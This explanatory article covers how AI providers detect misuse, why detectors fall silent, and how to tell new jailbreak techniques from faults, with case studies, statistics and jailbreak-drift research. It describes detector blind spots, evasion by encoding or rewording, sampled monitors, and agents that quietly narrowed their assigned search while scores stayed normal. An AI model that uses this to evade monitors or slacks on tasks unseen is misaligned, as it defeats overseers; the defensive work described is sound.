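# Detecting new kinds of AI misuse when existing detectors stop firing

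## What are misuse detectors, and in what ways do they fall silent?

Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, monitor them for misuse, which is any use by a person or group to cause harm or break the provider's rules. Some users, for example, try to get help with malware, fraud or weapons. A misuse detector is an automated check that flags suspected misuse, and each flag is called an alert. Most detectors start from cases that somebody has already seen or imagined. The builders pick out a feature of those cases, called a signature, and the detector searches new traffic for it.

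When such a detector goes quiet, the misuse may have stopped, or it may be continuing in a form that the detector does not flag, which is a detection gap. The silence could itself be a hint that people have moved on to something new. This reasoning draws on computer security, studies of AI safeguards and the providers' own reports, but it is not an established method with its own name and literature. How far it can go depends on what detectors do and on what exactly has gone quiet.

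### One request, from refusal to ban

When a user asks a model to find a flaw in a company's server and write code to exploit it, the first obstacle is the model itself, because developers train models to refuse such requests. Users who expect a refusal often try a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer anyway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The set consists of attacks built to beat older models, so neither figure describes ordinary traffic. A refusal stops the answer but doesn't alert the developer, so whether anyone there learns of it depends on the checks around the model.

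OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes those checks. For higher-risk uses, small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to resume or block it. Every conversation also goes through a two-stage scan. First, a fast classifier tests only whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Conversations it flags go to a slower language model, the "safety reasoner", which classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it if it is high-risk. The reasoner never receives conversations that the fast classifier let through, so the lack of an alert from the reasoner is no evidence that those conversations are harmless.

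Even if the exploit code reaches the user, some providers review the exchange later with slower tools. Anthropic pairs its real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that search for jailbreaks. It also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries, which, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), reveals behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. These methods need stored traffic. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts. It therefore began to keep data for 30 days with its model Claude Fable 5. Until a system that stores the data on customers' own infrastructure is ready, eligible businesses can use the model with no retention, which means their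 traffic cannot be reviewed later.

Alerts also accumulate by account. When an account crosses a set risk threshold, OpenAI may pass it to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person. The account may then face extra monitoring, a stricter refusal setting, loss of the riskier capabilities, suspension or a ban. Human investigators can also look for misuse before an account is escalated. Anthropic's threat intelligence team compares account activity with typical usage, follows hacker forums and checks outside reports against internal data. Its stated purpose is to find patterns that existing detectors might miss.

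### How each kind of detector decides

The simplest detector looks for matches with known material. Anthropic computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each image that users upload to its own products and compares it with databases of known child sexual abuse material. The method takes little computation and its matches are rarely wrong, but it cannot detect an image that no one has catalogued.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, then scores new text. Its builders must first collect or produce those examples. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes generating synthetic examples from rules that staff write in ordinary language about what is allowed. The first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. This approach removes the need to collect real cases of each harm, but someone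 still has to think of the harm and write it into a rule.

With a language model as judge, the provider skips the special training and simply puts a question to a general model: is this user seeking help with a cyberattack? Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, describe a common way to turn the reply into a score. The prompt asks for a single character, 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the score is

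P(1) / (P(1) + P(0)),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each character. A judge of this type needs a written definition of the harm but no examples, so the provider can point it at a new kind of misuse by rewriting the prompt.

Training a judge on examples makes it more accurate, and part of the gain carries over to similar tasks. Martin and Roger trained an open model on cyber harm, then tested it on spotting dangerous actions by AI agents. It achieved 75% of the improvement that training directly on the new task would have brought. They also found that a model trained to detect harmful requests could keep doing so when the question changed. When given similar conversations and asked "is the user French?", it still answered yes to the harmful ones. Further training on general instructions largely fixed this. Without that training, a provider that rewrites the question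 to look for a new kind of misuse could still get answers to the old question.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. It needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals. A probe does not transfer between models, and OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ. Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up to the work on rule-based training data, added probes to a two-stage system and cut the extra computation to about an eighth. It reports that in over 1,700 hours of attacks on the resulting system, no human tester found a jailbreak that consistently drew detailed answers to all the target questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

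An account rule tracks behaviour, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits or a sudden spike in activity, and ignores the wording of individual requests. It needs a preset limit, some idea of normal use, and a reliable way to identify who is acting. Identifying the user is difficult because many people reach a model through another company's application, and OpenAI can attribute their traffic to individuals only if that company fills in an identifier field.

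### Thresholds and error rates

A detector raises an alert when a score passes a threshold, so the choice of threshold determines which errors the provider accepts. For example, a service might handle 100,000 conversations in one day, of which 100 are misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 (false positives) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 99,900 |
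| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The true positive rate, also known as recall, is the share of misuse that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Because harmless conversations are so much more common than misuse, only 80 of the 1,079 alerts, about 7%, concern real misuse. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless conversations. This is why Martin and Roger compare their strongest classifiers only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with extra weight on the low end.

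False positives hurt users too. In June 2026, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" The question triggered the safety filter, and he was moved to a weaker model, as he recounts in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A day or so later, the same question got a normal answer.

Providers publish some recall figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the full two-stage scan, run on a deliberately hard test set, had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, so it missed about one in five cybersecurity cases. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also reports recall of 74.9% for prompts alone and 79.8% for responses alone. If all three cybersecurity figures cover the same conversations, checking the prompt as well as the response added less than one percentage point, and the two checks mostly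 miss the same cases.

OpenAI built the test set from borderline production cases, conversations that its investigators had found, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in production. Someone had noticed or thought of every item in the set, so recall on it doesn't measure how much OpenAI misses of the misuse that nobody has noticed or thought of.

### Known signatures and unusual behaviour

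Computer security researchers faced this problem decades before chatbots. Specialists in intrusion detection, the search for break-ins on computer networks, distinguish two approaches. Signature-based detection compares activity with descriptions of known attacks, while anomaly detection models normal activity and flags departures from it. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), an early statement of the anomaly approach, starts from the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns in a system's audit records. Older literature calls the signature-based approach "misuse detection", but in the AI setting the term covers detecting misuse by either approach.

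Signatures miss new kinds of misuse. An anomaly detector can catch new misuse if it looks unusual, but it also flags harmless oddities and misses misuse that resembles ordinary traffic. *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, applies a similar division to AI services sold through the cloud, calling the two approaches "trait-based" and "discovery-based" analysis. In one of its examples, a customer who submits a great many different faces to a face-recognition service over time may be running surveillance. Another example groups customers by their patterns of use so that outliers stand out.

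Most of the detectors in the chain above are signature-based, even the sophisticated ones. A trained classifier generalizes beyond its examples, but it still works by measuring similarity to them. Anthropic used both approaches when it released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Classifiers covered the harms that staff had anticipated, such as the mass creation of social media accounts, while summaries of usage helped human reviewers notice unexpected patterns.

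### What "stops firing" can mean

A detector can fall silent in different ways, which call for different evidence. The obvious one is a fall in the number of alerts. In the invented example, suppose that users find a new trick and the true positive rate falls from 80% to 20%. The detector now flags 20 cases of misuse instead of 80, and the daily total falls from 1,079 alerts to 1,019, a drop of less than 6%. If alerts arrive independently of each other, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 33, so a fall of 60 on a single day would hardly stand out. The change would be clear at once in the number of alerts that a human reviewer confirms as misuse, which would fall from 80 to 20, but only if someone reviews the alerts or a fair sample of them.

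A detector can also fail to fire on misuse that someone discovers another way. For example, a victim complains or an investigator finds a boast on a forum, and the matching conversation turns out to have raised no alert. Such evidence, independent of the detector, is a second signal. One confirmed case proves that the detector missed something, which a falling alert count can only suggest. It does not show how many similar cases there are, and the total number of alerts may be steady or rising.

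A detector's scores can also fall gradually before any alerts disappear. If a detector's threshold is 0.90, a familiar type of fraud request might at first score around 0.98, then slide to 0.95 and 0.91 over some weeks. Every request still raises an alert, so a chart of alerts stays flat. When the scores reach 0.89, all the alerts stop at once. Anyone who had kept the scores as well as the alerts could have noticed the decline before then. Such a decline is one form of drift, a change in traffic or attacks that makes a fixed detector less accurate. An exact pattern match gives no such warning because it doesn't produce a score.

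### A new aim or a new technique

Novel misuse may have a new aim, causing a harm that the detectors' builders did not have in mind, or it may pursue an old aim by a new technique. The distinction matters because a detector can be good at catching one kind and nearly useless against the other.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested the two separately. They assembled 990 plain prompts, from benign to harmful, across 11 categories of harm, then produced more than 5,000 disguised versions by encoding the text, wrapping it in a story or having another model rewrite it. Some specialised detectors on the market recognised elaborate jailbreaks but missed harmful requests in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. LLM Guard, an open-source detector, had learned to recognise disguises, so it flagged none of the undisguised harmful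 prompts in nine of the 11 categories and only 3.3% in the other two.

When asked little more than whether a prompt was harmful, GPT-4 flagged every plain request about weapons of mass destruction and 96.7% of those about malware and hacking, but only 30% in the "expert advice" category. A general judge handles a wide range of aims better, but it depends on a definition of harm, and a bare question leaves that definition to the model. Mariaccia and colleagues tested only single text messages, used models that are now old, and had no access to the detectors that the big providers run in-house. The percentages have surely changed since, but the distinction between recognising a disguise and recognising a harm does not depend on them.

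Skilled testers can find new techniques for old aims without much difficulty. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found jailbreaks that worked across many cyber tasks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6's safeguards, often within hours. Unlike real attackers, the testers could see the safety reasoner's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. In such cases, the provider has defined the harm correctly but has no example of the new technique.

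The two kinds of novelty also affect alert counts differently. When people who used to trigger a detector adopt a new technique, their alerts stop, so there is at least a drop to look for. When people pursue a new aim that no detector ever covered, there are no earlier alerts for that aim, so the count can fall only if they have given up an older misuse that did trigger alerts.

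## When does a silent detector point to new misuse?

When a detector's alerts stop, the cause may be new misuse, but the users may also have left, the detector may have broken, or the gap may be due to chance. Chance is the easiest to assess, because a provider can calculate how often it would produce a gap of a given length.

### How long a silence has to last

Suppose a detector raises λ alerts a week on average, and each alert arrives independently of the others. The number of alerts then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none for t weeks is

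e^(−λt).

If a detector averages one alert a week, the chance of three weeks without an alert is e^(−3), or about 5%. For a detector that averages five alerts a week, the chance falls to 5% after about four days of silence, and for one that averages an alert a month, it takes three months. The rarer the misuse, the longer a detector has to be silent before the silence is informative.

The 5% figure is slightly too low, because the provider has to estimate λ from past alerts. Suppose its only evidence about the rate is ten alerts over ten weeks, and three silent weeks follow. If ten alerts fell at random within those 13 weeks, the chance that all of them would fall in the first ten weeks is (10/13)^10, or about 7%. A provider that runs many detectors will also get some false alarms. With 100 detectors that each average one alert a week, about five will have been silent for the past three weeks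 at any given time, purely by chance.

Bursts of alerts weaken the test much more. One person may retry a blocked request 20 times in an hour, or a jailbreak may appear on a forum and hundreds of people may try it the same evening. Suppose the average is still one alert a week, but the alerts come in bursts of four, about once every four weeks. The chance that no burst begins in three weeks is then e^(−0.75), or about 47%, and it falls to 5% only after 12 silent weeks. Counting accounts or campaigns instead of single alerts removes some of the clustering, if the company can tell which accounts belong together. A cruder check is to look for earlier gaps of the same length in the detector's history.

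### Five explanations and the checks that separate them

If chance is an unlikely explanation, five others remain.

| Why alerts fell | What else should be true | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Users left, or the provider banned them | The accounts behind the earlier alerts are inactive | Follow those accounts and compare the date of the fall with the dates of bans |
| The detector broke, or does not run on some of the traffic | Known misuse raises no alert, or the detector scores fewer conversations than the service handles | Send a known example through each route and compare the two counts |
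| The traffic mix changed | The alert rate within each product or customer group is the same as before | Recalculate the rate group by group |
| An earlier safeguard now blocks the requests | Refusals or blocks rose as alerts fell | Count blocks and alerts together |
| The misuse changed form | The same harm continues without alerts | Look for a second signal, then read the conversations it leads to |

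Bans are easy to check because the provider knows when it made them. Voluntary departures are harder to confirm, since a person who switches to a new account looks like one user leaving and another arriving. Someone who returns after a ban has a reason to try a different method, so a detector may go silent because of the ban and still be silent weeks later because of a new technique.

Alerts can fall steeply when the traffic mix changes, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose one product produces ten alerts per 100,000 conversations and another produces one. With 500,000 conversations a week in each, the provider gets 55 alerts a week. If 400,000 of those conversations move from the first product to the second, the weekly total drops to 19, although the alert rate within each product has not changed.

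Earlier safeguards can have an effect of similar size. A 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still publishes with its Responsible Scaling Policy describes four layers of safeguards, each meant to catch what got past the ones before it. An improvement in an early layer therefore leaves less for the later layers to flag. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, for example, the share of requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% with GPT-6 Astra. A detector that examined only the model's harmful answers would have lost about four-fifths of its alerts on that set, even though the requests were identical.

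How quickly alerts decline can also help identify the cause. A fault or a mass ban should stop alerts at a particular moment, which staff can compare with the log of software changes and account closures. A technique that spreads from user to user should reduce alerts gradually over days or weeks. This evidence is not conclusive, because alerts can also stop suddenly after scores have drifted slowly towards a threshold.

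Several explanations can be true at once. For example, a provider might tighten a classifier, which blocks many requests and reduces the number of alerts from later detectors. The blocked users might then look for a way around the classifier.

### Checking for a broken detector

Ordinary alerting rules are bad at detecting that their own data has stopped. Elastic's *No-data detection in Kibana Universal Alerting*, a guide to software that monitors computer systems, explains that a silent machine produces no rows of data, so a rule that compares rows with a limit has nothing to compare. To find silent machines, the guide's query lists every machine that reported at least once in a long recent period, 12 hours in the example, then keeps only those whose latest report is more than 15 minutes old.

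An AI provider could run the same kind of query on its detectors, with one entry for each product or stream of traffic. But the query would list only sources that reported during the look-back period. To find a stream on which the detector never ran, the provider needs a separate inventory of where its traffic goes.

A detector can also fail while still producing scores, for example after a faulty update that scores every conversation near zero. A seeded test can catch this by sending a known example of misuse through the live system and checking for an alert. The engineering commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends running these tests at regular intervals and treating the whole layer as compromised as soon as one example gets through without an alert.

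The test example has to travel by the same route as real traffic, because a company's own test account may carry a setting that exempts it from the detector. The wording should vary, because a retrained classifier may have learned to recognize the test examples. Analysts have to leave the seeded alerts out of the weekly count, since a detector that fires only on its own tests would otherwise appear to be catching misuse. A pass shows that the detector still catches the old technique, but not whether anyone still uses it.

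Some detectors examine only a sample of the traffic by design. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the shares of Anthropic's internal traffic that two monitors examine. These monitors look for dangerous actions by AI agents rather than misuse by people, but the same arithmetic applies to any sampled detector. For one category of internal traffic, the share is 0.2%. If 100 separate incidents occurred there, the sample would miss all of them with probability 0.998^100, or about 82%. A 95% chance of catching at least one would require about 1,500 incidents. When a monitor samples so little traffic, its silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

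### A worked example with invented figures

The provider can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the checks change the probability of each explanation. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose alerts have stopped and exactly one of three explanations is true: a fault, users who left, or a new technique for the same misuse. Before any check, the provider gives these probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Silence is equally likely under all three, so it doesn't favour any of them.

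A seeded test then passes. The chance of a pass is 0.05 if there is a fault, perhaps because the fault comes and goes, and 0.98 otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed result and divides by the sum of the products. For the new technique this gives

(0.1 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.098 / 0.515 ≈ 0.19.

Next, the provider checks a second signal, such as the number of victims reporting a certain type of fraud, and finds that it has stayed steady. The chance of this is 0.8 if there is a fault, 0.1 if the users left, and 0.8 if they are using a new technique.

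| Explanation | At the start | After the seeded test passes | After the second signal holds steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Users left | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| New technique | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The seeded test alone mostly strengthens the case that the users left. With the second signal alone, a fault would still be the most likely explanation, at 0.77, and a new technique would be at only 0.15. The two checks work together because each is evidence against a different alternative to the new technique.

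The result depends on the quality of both checks. If the test runs on the main product while the fault affects some other stream, it may well pass despite the fault. If the chance of that is 0.5 instead of 0.05, the final probability of a new technique is 0.25, and a fault is again the most likely explanation. The second signal can also mislead, because fraud reports may hold steady after the users have left if victims report a month late or the fraudsters have moved to another company's model. If the chance of that is 0.6 instead of 0.1, the final probability of a new technique is about 0.24. So the best second signal is one that somebody can trace to the provider's own traffic, whether it comes from usage data or an outside complaint.

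The starting probability matters just as much. If the provider had started with 0.02 for a new technique and divided the rest between the other two in the same proportion as before, the same two results would have raised it only to about 0.2. Nobody has published real values for these quantities, so the calculation can help the provider decide which check to run next, but it can't produce a trustworthy percentage.

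### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a fault of this kind in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic said many of the vendors could not have screened out would-be attackers, even less capable ones.

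The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received nothing. The safeguards had been missing from this traffic since Anthropic first introduced them, so a chart of its alerts would have shown no fall, and there was no past rate to use in the Poisson test.

There was still reason to expect alerts, because some of the contractors were red-teamers, people paid to try to draw harmful answers from a model. Anthropic later used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people sent during the gap, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure, which leaves 440 from elsewhere, or about nine a week. The original classifiers would not have flagged exactly the same conversations. But the red-teamers were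 in effect running seeded tests on this traffic for months, and comparing their work with the alert log would have exposed the fault.

Of the 440 transcripts, 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. Nothing they read was clearly worrying, but a few conversations covered material that could serve either harmless or harmful ends. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

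The review leaves some room for doubt. Anthropic writes that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at a vendor before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been a genuine attempt, a random sample of 30 would have had only an 8% chance of including it. The argument from short conversations assumes that real help with a biological weapon takes repeated contact over weeks, as ai.rud.is summarises it. The blogger thezvi (2026) disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because a group that lacks only one piece of knowledge might get it in a single exchange.

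Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is explains how Anthropic found the gap. In the month the gap closed, an outside tip led the company to contractors who had exploited a flaw on the feedback platforms to obtain an access key. Anthropic could have discovered the missing classifiers through that investigation, but neither source connects the two.

Anthropic did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, which it published while the classifiers were still off. It has since raised its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low" and writes that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Thezvi recounts at least one other such issue, in which misconfigured filters let unwanted transcripts into Anthropic's training data for several model generations. Staff found out only while investigating odd behaviour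 in a recent model.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* concludes from the classifier fault that the switch that turns off blocking should never turn off logging. It also proposes that a separate service record each request before the system accepts it, so that an automated check can compare what went in with what came out. This check doesn't need an alert history or an estimate of how much misuse to expect, so it could have exposed this gap on the first day.

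### The missing AI case

No published case has come to light in which falling alerts gave the first warning of new AI misuse. This may be partly because companies rarely publish alert counts. The case studies in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), for example, focus on who the attackers were and how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of their work. A company that found new misuse through a quiet detector might also keep it private, since announcing it would tell other users which detector to avoid. The public record therefore can't show whether the method has ever worked.

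The nearest case in Anthropic's August report concerns AI agents, not misuse by people. Several copies of Claude were assigned to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One copy decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and wrote this in a notebook that all the copies shared. Others did the same. The automated scores stayed normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and read the notebook. A shortfall in results, not in alerts, led to the discovery, and the explanation was already in the notebook in plain text.

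### When one part of a COVID-19 test failed

The best-documented case of a failed test that became a signal comes from medicine. A PCR test copies chosen stretches of a virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. The TaqPath test for COVID-19 looks for three of these stretches, called targets, in the N, ORF1ab and S genes. The Alpha variant lacks six letters of the S gene's code. *Combined Use of RT-qPCR and NGS for Identification and Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*, a study from Florida, reports that as a result the S target appears late or not at all, while the other two still show up.

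Laboratories call this S-gene target failure. *Enhancing epidemiological surveillance of the emergence of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* defines it as a test in which N and ORF1ab are both detected within 30 cycles of copying but S is never detected. The 30-cycle limit excludes weak samples, in which a target can go undetected simply because there is little virus.

Sequencing, which reads the virus's genetic code, first picked up Alpha in Kent in September 2020, according to *Spatio-temporal surveillance and early detection of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern*. Researchers did not begin using the failed target as an indicator of Alpha until December, when it let them trace the variant's spread through tests that laboratories had run anyway. By this measure, Alpha caused about 5% of cases in England in early November and probably more than 95% by the end of January 2021. When the first Omicron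 variant, BA.1, arrived in November 2021, the same failure gave a quick indication of it. Sequencing took eight to 14 days and covered only about a tenth of positive tests in England.

If the test had used only the S target, a person with Alpha would have tested negative, and the spread of the variant could have looked like a fall in infections. The other two targets, N and ORF1ab, showed that the sample contained virus and that the copying had worked, so the cause of the missing S result had to be in the S gene or the part of the test that looks for it. They also identified the positive tests, which made it possible to calculate the share in which S was missing. *High throughput diagnostics and dynamic risk assessment of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern* reports that this share had passed 70% at one large English laboratory by the beginning of January 2021. The laboratory could still tell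 patients that they were infected, because the other two targets remained reliable.

The other targets could not distinguish a changed virus from a fault that affected only the S part of the test, so researchers needed sequencing to tell them apart. *Tracking SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 dissemination* reports that laboratories in Portugal sequenced 86 samples with the failure and found Alpha in 79 (92%). Researchers could therefore use the 3,367 failures among 36,651 positive tests as a rough measure of Alpha's spread. The other seven samples show that the failure was not specific to Alpha. *Comparison and Sensitivity Evaluation of Three Different Commercial Real-Time Quantitative PCR Kits* reports that 1–5% of sequenced samples already had the failure before Alpha emerged. While Alpha was still rare, these other cases could have accounted for a good share of the failures.

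Poor record-keeping can hide a missing result. South Africa monitored test quality by tracking how many copying cycles each target needed. A low number normally means a lot of virus, but the software recorded a missing S target as zero cycles. *How South Africa Used National Cycle Threshold (Ct) Values to Continuously Monitor* reports that the typical S value therefore fell far below those of the other two genes in the later waves of the epidemic. Someone who looked only at the S values could have mistaken a missing result for a very strong one.

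The signal also missed variants that left the S target intact. Delta samples usually tested positive for all three targets, so in April 2021, when most cases in England were Alpha, the return of the S target became the sign of a new variant. Later, the test tracked the Omicron lineages BA.1, BA.4 and BA.5 by their S target failure, but most BA.2 lineages did not produce this failure because they lack the deletion.

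An AI provider could copy this arrangement by running several detectors that examine different features of the same accounts. Suppose an account rule flags 200 accounts a week because they open in batches and send nearly identical requests, and a text classifier for scam scripts normally flags 180 of them. If the rule still flags 200 but the classifier now flags only 60, the users probably haven't left, and a change in the overall traffic mix is unlikely to be the cause. A seeded test of the classifier and a human reading of some of the 140 accounts it didn't flag would then take the place of sequencing.

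This works only if the detectors fail separately. OpenAI's checks of prompts and of responses would make a poor pair for cybersecurity, since they appear to miss mostly the same cases. A virus with changes in all three of TaqPath's targets would have tested negative, and a person trying to avoid detection can change several features at once.

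## How fast do detectors lose track of new attacks?

A provider has time to notice and retrain if a detector degrades over months, but not if it fails overnight. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured the pace most directly in *JailbreaksOverTime*, by training a jailbreak detector on one month of dated prompts and testing it on the next nine months.

### Nine months without retraining

Privacy restrictions rule out testing on providers' real traffic, so the researchers assembled a substitute dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked these by hand because the original labels were unreliable.

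The other 3,000 jailbreaks are partly simulated. They come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks using archived copies of the site. About half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices who take whatever is well known. The rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest trend. The pool contained only 76 templates, each a reusable text with a gap for the harmful request. The researchers filled every gap with a different request so a detector could not succeed by memorizing the requests.

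The detector was a language model with three billion parameters, small by current standards. With its threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. With a looser threshold of 1%, it missed 2.5% in the final month. The apparent speed of the decline therefore depends on how many false positives the provider accepts.

These percentages are based on few cases. The dataset has roughly 390 jailbreaks a month, so 5.5% is about 21 prompts, and one newly popular template could account for all of them. The study is good evidence that a fixed detector can get worse within months, but it doesn't establish a rate that applies to other detectors or years.

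Other areas of computer security have longer records, and some show much steeper declines. *Moirae* (2026) reports tests of a detector of malicious Android apps trained on apps from 2011–2016. It was right about 92% of the time on apps from 2017 and 62% on apps from 2021. *DRIFT* (2026) examines detectors for web addresses that malware generates automatically. Models trained on data from 2023 started with fairly low error rates but got worse quickly within one or two years, so retraining once only postpones the problem.

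### Scores that fall before the misses

The jailbreak detector gave each prompt a confidence score. Piet and colleagues recorded each day's lowest score for a jailbreak, then averaged these daily minimums over 28 days. The averaged minimum drifted down slowly. The daily minimum can give earlier warning than the average score, because most jailbreaks may still be easy to recognize when the hardest ones are already close to the threshold.

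The researchers could draw this line because they knew which prompts were jailbreaks. A provider doesn't know this about live traffic, where the lowest-scoring prompts are probably harmless. Looking only at flagged prompts doesn't help, because their scores are never below the threshold. The provider needs jailbreaks it has identified another way, such as recent examples from forums that it runs through the detector as seeded tests, or cases found through a second signal.

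### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label all the traffic every week to retrain the detector would cost far too much, so Piet and colleagues tried self-labelling. People label only the first month of prompts. After that, the current detector labels each week's prompts, and the researchers add those labels to the training data as if they were correct and train a new detector.

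At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector retrained weekly on its own labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period. A detector retrained on true labels caught the same share, and one that was never retrained caught 95.8%. These figures are averages over ten training runs, with a margin of error of two percentage points for the detector that was never retrained and less than a tenth of a point for the other two.

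Self-labelling can keep up with gradual changes in attacks, but a sudden change may leave a detection gap. Suppose a new variant of a familiar jailbreak scores 0.93 where the old one scored 0.98, and the threshold is 0.90. The detector still labels the variant a jailbreak, so the next detector learns from it and may then recognize variants that are slightly further from the original. If a completely new technique scores 0.10, the detector labels it harmless, and each round of retraining on such labels reinforces the mistake.

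When people labelled only the first week instead of the first month, self-labelling helped less, and its benefit disappeared as retraining became less frequent. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining after one week of human labels | On its own labels | On true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Every month | 95.6% | 99.8% |
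| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |

Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing power by retraining on only the half of the data about which the detector was least certain. At a false positive rate of 1%, this caught 97.8% of attacks, compared with 99.8% for retraining on everything and 98.0% for not retraining at all. They ran each variation only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. But the two-point drop from full retraining suggests that retraining a detector on its own labels works poorly when it uses only the prompts it is least certain about, probably because it labels many of them wrongly.

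Martin and Roger tested a version in which the labels come from a slower, more accurate process. Their model reasoned about each conversation before labelling it, then trained on those labels to answer immediately with a single character. After five rounds, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels. The data stayed the same throughout, so the experiment didn't test changing attacks. The result suggests that a provider could use a slow judge to correct a fast detector, as long as the judge also sees conversations that the detector let through.

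### Judging a prompt by its effect

For sudden changes, Piet and colleagues built a second method that ignores how a jailbreak is worded. It assumes that a reusable jailbreak will make a model answer many different harmful requests.

First, an automated filter checks the model's responses and keeps only the prompts that led to harmful ones. The researchers did not use their own detector as the filter because it would have discarded the jailbreaks it had missed. A language model separates the reusable part of each prompt from the specific request, which it did correctly in 95% of cases. The system then combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to a test model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

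Counting types of harm avoids mistaking a single-purpose prompt for a reusable one. When a long prompt was written for one request, the test model may ignore the new requests and answer the original one ten times. All ten answers are harmful, but they contain only one type of harm, so the prompt gets a low score.

On the main dataset, the method caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful output and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 4.1%, the share missed, as the share caught.) It caught only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts because its first step drops those that did not produce a harmful response. The retrained detector caught 99.8% of all attempts on this familiar material at the same false positive rate.

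The order reversed on AutoDAN and GCG, two families of attacks absent from the dataset. In both, a program searches for text that weakens a model's refusals, whereas people wrote the jailbreaks in the dataset. The last two columns show what share of the prompts that produced harmful output were caught.

| Unseen attack | Prompts tested | Produced harmful output | Caught by effect | Caught by the retrained detector |
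|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 79% | 14% |

The samples are less varied than their size suggests. The researchers made the 1,600 AutoDAN prompts by pairing 32 attack texts with 50 requests, and the 1,200 GCG prompts by pairing 24 attack texts with 50 requests. Most of the misses came from the separation step, which worked poorly when part of the prompt was gibberish.

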